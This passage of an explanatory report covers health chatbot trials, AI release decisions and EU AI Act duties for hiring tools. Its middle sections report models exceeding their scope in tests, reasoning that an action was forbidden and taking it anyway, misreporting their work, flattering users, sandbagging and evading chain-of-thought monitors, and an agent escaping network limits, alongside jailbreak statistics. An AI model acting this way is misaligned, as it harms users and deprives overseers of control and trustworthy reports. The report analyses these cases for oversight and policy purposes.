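OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment, which partly answers such findings. The statement warns users and may help in court. But a person with asthma who asks whether to wait until morning is already using the product for triage, and a general disclaimer will not help if the reply tells them to wait. In June, OpenAI claimed that a newer model is better at recognising urgent cases, which addresses the problem more directly. The Mount Sinai researchers stress that they tested one version at one time, and they plan to test later ones.

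Their study did not include real users either, so the actual harm could be larger or smaller than the test suggests. People in the Oxford trial left out important details, which would probably make the advice worse. But someone who can hardly breathe may call an ambulance whatever a chatbot recommends. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Sumant Ranji distinguishes the human causes of error in the Oxford trial from the models' own mistakes. A developer needs evidence about both, because a clearer interface can help with incomplete questions but cannot correct a model that predicts respiratory failure and still recommends waiting.

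### The clinics in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports much more encouraging results for GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. The study took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year. In January 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check the officers' work.

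AI Consult runs in the background of the patient's electronic record. When the clinician finishes typing a diagnosis or a prescription, the model reads the notes and returns a colour, without the clinician having to ask a question. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a possible danger, and the clinician has to acknowledge the warning before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision, and the patient never sees the model's answer.

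Penda had audited an earlier version by reviewing 100 randomly chosen cases. Reviewers found nothing unsafe in 99 of them, and the other lacked enough information to judge. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 3% of outputs being unsafe, or about 30 a day at Penda's patient volume. This would have been weak evidence for letting a chatbot treat people, but it was more reasonable evidence for a trial in which a trained person checked each suggestion and Penda's staff quickly reviewed any case where a patient came to harm.

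The study randomly assigned clinicians within 15 clinics to work with the tool or without it. The 57 clinicians with access saw 20,589 patients and the 49 without it saw 18,990. (The total is 39,579, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.) A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that raters still found a diagnostic error in nearly 30% of visits with AI and a treatment error in nearly half. The tool was easily better than the same clinics without it, but these error rates would have exceeded almost any fixed limit on errors.

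It is less clear that patients recovered better. Penda telephoned them about eight days later, and only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. If the patients are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 percentage points better with AI to 0.1 worse. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way.

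The raters also judged the notes without seeing the patients. A tool that reminds clinicians to record a missing detail will make the notes look better even if the treatment stays the same. Better record-keeping might explain part of the largest improvement, a 32% reduction in history-taking errors, but it is less likely to explain the reduction in inappropriate prescriptions.

OpenAI funded the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Seven authors worked there. Random assignment and blind rating limit a sponsor's influence, and the paper openly reports the weak result for patients. Still, OpenAI sells the model and has an interest in the conclusion, so an independent replication would be more useful than another study by the same partners.

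The team also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1 found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the 13% reduction the doctors found. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors the doctors missed, but it may also favour care that follows another OpenAI model's suggestions. This result also bears on HealthBench, which uses GPT-4.1 as its grader.

The most useful finding for a developer may be how much the tool's benefit depended on the clinic. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than colleagues for whom the software ran silently. Penda found that the warnings were mostly sound but its staff were ignoring them. The benefit grew after Penda made the software faster, trained respected colleagues to demonstrate it, and showed each clinician how often they left a warning unresolved. GPT-4o was no more capable in March than in February,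 so no test of the model alone could have predicted the change.

### A doctor, a web search or no advice

The three studies use different baselines. The Oxford trial compared people using a chatbot with people using a web search or their own judgement. The Penda study compared clinicians with other clinicians. The Mount Sinai study compared ChatGPT Health with the agreed view of three doctors who had guidelines available, a stricter standard than one doctor working alone. It did not test a telephone nurse or a search engine on the same 60 scenarios, so it shows that the chatbot made serious mistakes but not whether its users would have done better elsewhere.

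A doctor is the right baseline when the chatbot takes a doctor's place, for instance if an insurer makes its customers consult a chatbot before booking an appointment. Many people at home would otherwise use a search engine, and others would do nothing. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to health care is limited.

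The choice of baseline can change whether a chatbot appears to help or harm people. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, and a chatbot tells 48 of them to go to hospital, as in the Mount Sinai test. Half of the 100 follow its advice, and the rest do what they would have done anyway. If 60 of the 100 would have gone without any advice, about 54 now go, which is six fewer. If only 30 would have gone, perhaps because they have no insurance or live far from a hospital, about 39 now go, which is nine more. On these assumptions, the chatbot increases the number who get to hospital if fewer than 48% would have gone without it.

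OpenAI offers the same chatbot to the people it harms and the people it helps. It cannot use the benefit to one group to justify harm to the other if it could avoid that harm with little downside. For example, it could have the chatbot send anyone with worsening asthma to emergency care, which would be better advice for both groups.

A developer has to study people to learn what share of them would have sought care anyway. Bean and colleagues want developers to test health chatbots with diverse, real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. An obvious objection is that such tests are too slow. The newest model in the Oxford trial was nearly two years old when the trial appeared in a journal, and a developer that waited that long for each result would never release a current model.

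Much of that delay comes from academic publishing, and a developer could run a similar trial much faster. It would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 44% to 50% in the share of people who choose the right action. The total is less than twice the size of the Oxford trial, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many people within days. Participants would still be reading from a script, without the pain or fear that might change how they use the chatbot's answer. So the developer would also need to contact some real users after their conversations, with their consent, to find out what they did next and whether they recovered.

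## Models released, restricted or withheld after testing

A trial with real users protects people only if the developer measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update on a small number of ChatGPT users, who liked it. The company then released the update to everyone and had to withdraw it within days. In 2026 OpenAI restricted some of one new model's capabilities and shelved another model, while Anthropic withheld a model from the general public. No law forbade any of these releases, so each company relied on its own tests and rules.

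### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had run automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, and safety tests that dealt mainly with malicious users. It had also run an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and habits of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test.

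Staff who try out each model before launch were less satisfied. Some thought the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, and launched it because the users had responded well.

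OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. If people like flattery, adding participants only produces the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. The test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would score well in both training and the test. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened an older one that had kept sycophancy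 in check, and that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its expert testers. That is easy to see in hindsight. But OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and if they raised concerns about every release, their warnings would carry little information. Still, the company could have asked the testers what felt wrong and written a quick test for it. This would have delayed the update only briefly, and nobody urgently needed it.

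OpenAI then changed its release rules. It had mostly used tests of deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked a launch. The company committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

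In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o release in a day because the model ran on computers it controlled, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence before releasing one.

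### Claude Mythos Preview

Switching off a model cannot undo some of the damage caused by misuse, such as the theft of data. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

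Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on severe risks, had not required the restriction. It based the decision on what the model had done in testing, not on a predefined capability threshold. The people who made the decision deserve credit for it, but the written rules would have allowed a general release.

Restricted access disadvantages everyone outside the programme. A small company that maintains its own software faces the same attackers as Microsoft but cannot use the model to look for flaws in that software. It benefits only when the larger organisations in the programme repair products it uses.

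Anthropic has since offered other powerful models, including Claude Fable 5, to ordinary customers. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note on that later model by the consultancy Futurum Group, still lists Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak and a Google programme for vetted defenders among the programmes that limit the most capable cybersecurity tools to trusted users. Futurum concludes that the capabilities businesses can buy off the shelf are a step behind those the developers know their models have.

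### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under a threshold it had written in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, sets two alternative criteria for the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model meets the first if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It meets the second if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

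On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is sensible when waiting would leave a possibly dangerous model under weaker protection.

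OpenAI published the evidence for the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

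Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both well defended. It produced an attack that broke out of the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are closer to the definition of Critical than the benchmark scores are, because the flaws were new. The tests covered only one browser and one operating system, not "many" systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it chose the more cautious conclusion.

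OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It did so because OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days before the pause became public that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down.

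OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme. It promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

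Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra and tried to withhold one of its abilities. OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model, but it works only if the safeguards hold. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would still have about an 83% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect abuse and is stricter with accounts it considers risky, which should lower that chance. *Path to Astra* does not report how often jailbreaks succeed against all the safeguards together.

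### Disagreement about Astra's behaviour

A model this capable could also do damage without a malicious user, so OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running in July and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best follows its developer's intentions. The announcement did not give the number of tests, so readers cannot use it to calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would attack.

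The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also used simulations but obtained the opposite ranking. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. Astra sometimes went ahead even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it reasoned that an action was not permitted but took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless.

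Both tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so safeguards do not explain the difference. The results may differ because OpenAI improved Astra's behaviour with the Hugging Face incident in mind and then tested it on a similar situation, while AISI tested it with a different temptation. AISI cautioned that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation, which could have made it less careful. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Astra exceeds its authority in ordinary use. But a developer with only its own test would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

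OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests, includes alignment evaluations that AISI and Apollo Research did before the launch. OpenAI published it on the day of release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also admits that one safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's monitoring software reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and stops suspicious work. Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI points out that Astra was following instructions and that it otherwise violates restrictions less often.

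As further evidence of better behaviour, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* objects to drawing general conclusions about alignment from mundane tasks. The objection seems right for rare, severe failures, which everyday coding work may never provoke. But such work is the right test for a company that wants to know how often the agent will delete the wrong folder.

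### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had shelved the model because of its own safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for how it reported its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

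Most of the remaining detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report based partly on an interview with Jain. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had and had not done. Rai adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

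The new model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, which customers would have noticed. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. If a user asks an agent to update a budget and the file is locked, a lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one may search the user's email for the password. Training that rewards finished budgets will encourage the search, and a test that counts only finished budgets will record it as an improvement.

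These accounts don't give the number of tests, the failure rate or any limit the model had to meet. Digital Trends describes the problem as a regression, which suggests that OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, the model it would replace. If so, the decision was easier than one about a first release, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

In a separate incident on 20 September, another model, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and much other work with its most capable models.

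OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. After repairs, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route.

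METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, also found weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

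### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may be far more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6, in which case releasing it would be consistent with shelving GPT-6.1. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Results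 for all three models on the same test would show which explanation is right.

The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. Mowshowitz argues that a model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores is less well aligned, because tests become more misleading as models become more capable. The model's greater test awareness gives his argument some support, but does not show how much the scores overstate its good behaviour.

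### Who decides, and under which rules

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the chief executive, or someone he appoints, who makes the decision. A committee of the board oversees the process. For a model at the Critical level, the company must have strong safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it concluded that Astra's did.

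The framework covers severe harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, so it would not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update. Either set of rules could have applied to GPT-6.1. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block launches for deceptive or unreliable behaviour, and *Path to Astra* requires models with advanced cybersecurity abilities to meet a very high standard of alignment. In the published remarks, Jain does not specify which rule GPT-6.1 failed.

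In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training, before a model is ready for release. This could be useful because the two break-ins and escapes of that summer happened during tests and training, so a review just before launch would have come too late.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

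One argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses, it may only let a less careful one get ahead. But competitors are seldom far behind, so Anthropic may rarely have the lead that would require it to stop. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If both companies reason this way, each can use the other's conduct to justify lowering its own standard.

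### How precise the written rules are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers. The researchers, from SaferAI, based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each developer on every criterion and published a supporting quotation and a reason for each score.

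| | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, the highest | 34% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% |
| Cohere, the lowest | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion | 54% |

The study found that most frameworks were unclear about who makes the final decision and who can veto it. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so outsiders could not predict when they would take them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether staff had followed the rules.

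These scores measure written promises, so a company can behave better than its framework, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or worse. The scoring involves judgement, and the standard comes from earlier work co-written by one of the study's authors. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the February revision.

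The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. Most developers could therefore make their decision rules much clearer by using practices that already exist. They may hesitate because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a company that writes "may consider" is less likely to violate its framework than one that writes "will stop".

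### Commercial pressure

The people who approve a release work for the company that profits from it, as at Waymo. OpenAI was raising funds at a $1.25 trillion valuation when it released GPT-6.2, and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg. Either company can lose customers or investors if it delays a release. If a model narrowly failed a test and management then reinterpreted the result, people outside the company might not learn of it.

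Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back, which is good evidence against the claim that they release whatever they build. Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview generally, although its own policy did not require this. OpenAI delayed Astra, paused training twice and cancelled a launch shortly before its annual developer conference.

These decisions are weaker evidence that the companies would hold back a model when doing so would hurt them most. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to shelve GPT-6.1, because large companies will not pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It kept the underlying model for further development, still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and lost less than two months. Anthropic could still provide Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest companies, and the restriction advertised how powerful the model was.

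Customers liked the GPT-4o update but testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI sided with the customers and released it. The company has promised to decide differently next time. GPT-6.1 is only a partial test of that promise. The model was better at finishing its tasks, but outsiders know of no A/B test of it, and nobody can say whether users would have liked it.

Outside testers reduce the problem only if the company gives them access early and lets them publish. AISI's results for Astra were much less favorable than OpenAI's, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI relies on. But none of them could block a release. OpenAI could act before lawmakers decide whether to require outside audits. It could announce the limits for its next model before testing begins, have AISI run some of the tests, and publish the results even if it decides not to release the model.

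## What developers and deployers each have to do

An outside test may show that GPT-6 Astra attacks systems outside its permitted scope, but it will not show that a supermarket's hiring tool ranks handwritten applications too low. Developers' own safety frameworks would also miss that fault because they mostly deal with severe harms such as cyberattacks, so a company closer to the applicants has to look for it.

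Suppose the supermarket chain buys its ranking tool from a software vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer can test how well it reads CVs in general. The vendor can test the finished product, including its filters and scoring, on applications from many employers. Only the chain can test the product on its own forms with its own recruiters. The European Union's AI Act gives duties to all three companies, while in the United States the division of duties depends more on contracts and lawsuits.

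### When the EU's rules apply

The Act calls a company that supplies a model or system a "provider". It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the regulation postponed the duties for hiring software and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

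Other parts of the Act already apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to disclose certain interactions with AI, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. If the chain used a chatbot to interview applicants, the applicants would have to be able to tell that it was one. Until December 2027, however, the Act will not require the chain to tell applicants about software that ranks their applications without interacting with them, although data protection law may require it sooner.

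### What the developer and the vendor must test

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's developer to give the vendor, and other companies building on the model, documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. If the developer knows that the model reads handwriting poorly, the vendor should learn of it from this documentation. But the developer does not have to test the model for hiring, and may never have tried it on a handwritten form. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act.

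The vendor has more to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against those that remain, and give the chain the information and, where appropriate, the training to use the tool properly. Before the sale, it must test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance, which are in effect acceptance criteria.

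Article 9 requires that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold. One vendor might accept a tool that wrongly rejects 1% of qualified disabled applicants, and another might accept 5%. Each could write down its threshold, meet it and call the remaining risk acceptable.

The vendor also makes that judgement largely by itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside certification body. The Commission can change this. Public authorities can also investigate a tool once it is on sale, so a vendor that sets a clearly unreasonable threshold takes a legal risk. Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice, but they could specify how to measure errors and still leave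 the vendor to decide how many are acceptable.

Legal scholars have proposed ways to fill the gap. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original draft unworkable. It recommended considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and more involvement from the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). That standard would require the vendor to make cheap improvements, but it would not settle whether to sell a tool that still rejects too many good applicants.

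Article 9 may not cover some of the chain's worst errors. The tool threatens a fundamental right if it ranks women or disabled people too low. It is less clear that any fundamental right is at stake when the tool loses good applicants because their CVs have an unusual layout, though the harm to them may be just as real. A separate article requires the vendor to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, so the chain has a figure to check.

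### What passes to the employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the chain to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who cannot overrule the ranking would lack the necessary authority. To the extent that the chain controls the input data, it must also make sure that they suit the tool's purpose. If the instructions cover only typed CVs, the chain should send photographs of handwritten forms to a recruiter instead.

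The chain must tell employees' representatives and affected workers before it uses such a system at work, and must tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. However, Article 26 does not require the chain to test the system on its own applications before it starts using it, which is a strange omission because only the chain knows that a third of the forms are handwritten.

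An employer can also take over the vendor's duties, sometimes without realising it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the chain becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the tool, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A store manager who pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them may well have changed its purpose in this way. The chain would then need its own risk management system and would have to test the chatbot before using it.

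In such cases, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company whose customer ignored such a prohibition, but it means that a chain that ignored one would have to test the tool with the least help. The exemption would probably not protect a developer whose usage policy allows candidate ranking under certain conditions.

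The vendor in the original example has a stronger claim to information, because it must have a written agreement with the model's developer that specifies the information, technical access and other assistance it needs to comply with the Act. A sensible agreement would also require the developer to tell it about model updates in advance, so that the vendor can repeat its tests before the ranking changes.

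### Who monitors the tool and who can stop it

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, each company will see a different part of the tool's performance:

| | What it can monitor | Whom it should warn | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Misuse and faults across customers, if it can see their requests | The vendor | The vendor's access to the model |
| Vendor | Rankings across employers | Employers and, after serious incidents, the authorities | The tool, for one employer or all of them |
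| Supermarket chain | What recruiters do with the rankings, and whom they hire | The vendor and the authorities | Its own use of the tool |
| Public authority | Complaints, incident reports and documents it demands | The public and other authorities | Sale or use of the tool |

The chain can usually act fastest. If it has reason to believe that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, Article 26 requires the chain to suspend the tool and to inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. The vendor then has to find out whether other employers have the same problem.

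Some faults are too small for one employer to detect reliably. Suppose the tool passes 30% of younger applicants to a recruiter but only 28% of equally qualified applicants over 40. The chain receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from people over 40. At the usual 5% significance level, it has only about a 43% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor with a hundred customers like this one would almost certainly detect it in their combined million applications. Across those customers, the tool would be keeping about 4,000 older applicants a year from reaching a recruiter.

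To find this gap, the vendor needs to know the applicants' ages, which employers may not collect or may be unwilling to share. It also needs someone to judge which applicants were equally qualified. A rule that makes the vendor responsible for discrimination will therefore achieve little unless the vendor can get the data to measure it.

### How usage policies pass duties on

A model developer can impose duties by contract before December 2027 and outside Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI already require their customers to have a person review such hiring decisions, and Anthropic also requires them to tell applicants that AI is being used.

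In the example, however, the developer's customer is the vendor, while the chain's recruiters should do the reviewing. The vendor therefore has to repeat the requirement in its own contract with the chain, or the chain may never hear of it.

In its 2025 policy update, Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses, so a vendor could have argued that a ranking seen only by recruiters was exempt. That argument is much harder to make under the current policy, which specifically covers the ranking of job candidates.

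The main advantage of these policies is speed. A developer can add a condition within weeks of discovering a problem, but it can remove the condition just as quickly. A rejected applicant also generally has no contract with the developer to enforce.

Enforcement is difficult even for the developer. Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the company's policy through detection and monitoring. A classifier could probably detect a request to rank thousands of CVs, but not whether a recruiter at another company had read any of them. If the model runs where the developer cannot see the requests, as Claude Gov did for the Pentagon, the developer cannot even tell that someone is ranking applicants.

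The developer could instead require the vendor to collect evidence. Logs might show that a recruiter approved 400 rankings in four hours, an average of 36 seconds each, and changed none. That would be suspicious, though the rankings might also have been right.

A better method would be for the vendor to add fictional applications with deliberately wrong rankings and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct 20 out of 50, human review catches roughly 40% of such errors. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, review would reduce that to about 1.2%. The vendor could report that figure to the developer without handing over anybody's CV. The test would measure whether the required review catches errors, though recruiters might resent it and might work more carefully while they know it is running.

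A developer also needs a proportionate penalty. If it cuts off the vendor because one supermarket ignored the rules, every employer that followed them loses the tool too. The vendor may not believe such a drastic threat. A contract that lets the developer require the vendor to suspend one employer would make the threat more credible. The developer could also require vendors to register hiring tools before launch. OpenAI dropped registration for its customers in 2022, but registering a few high-stakes uses would take far less work than registering everything.

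### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

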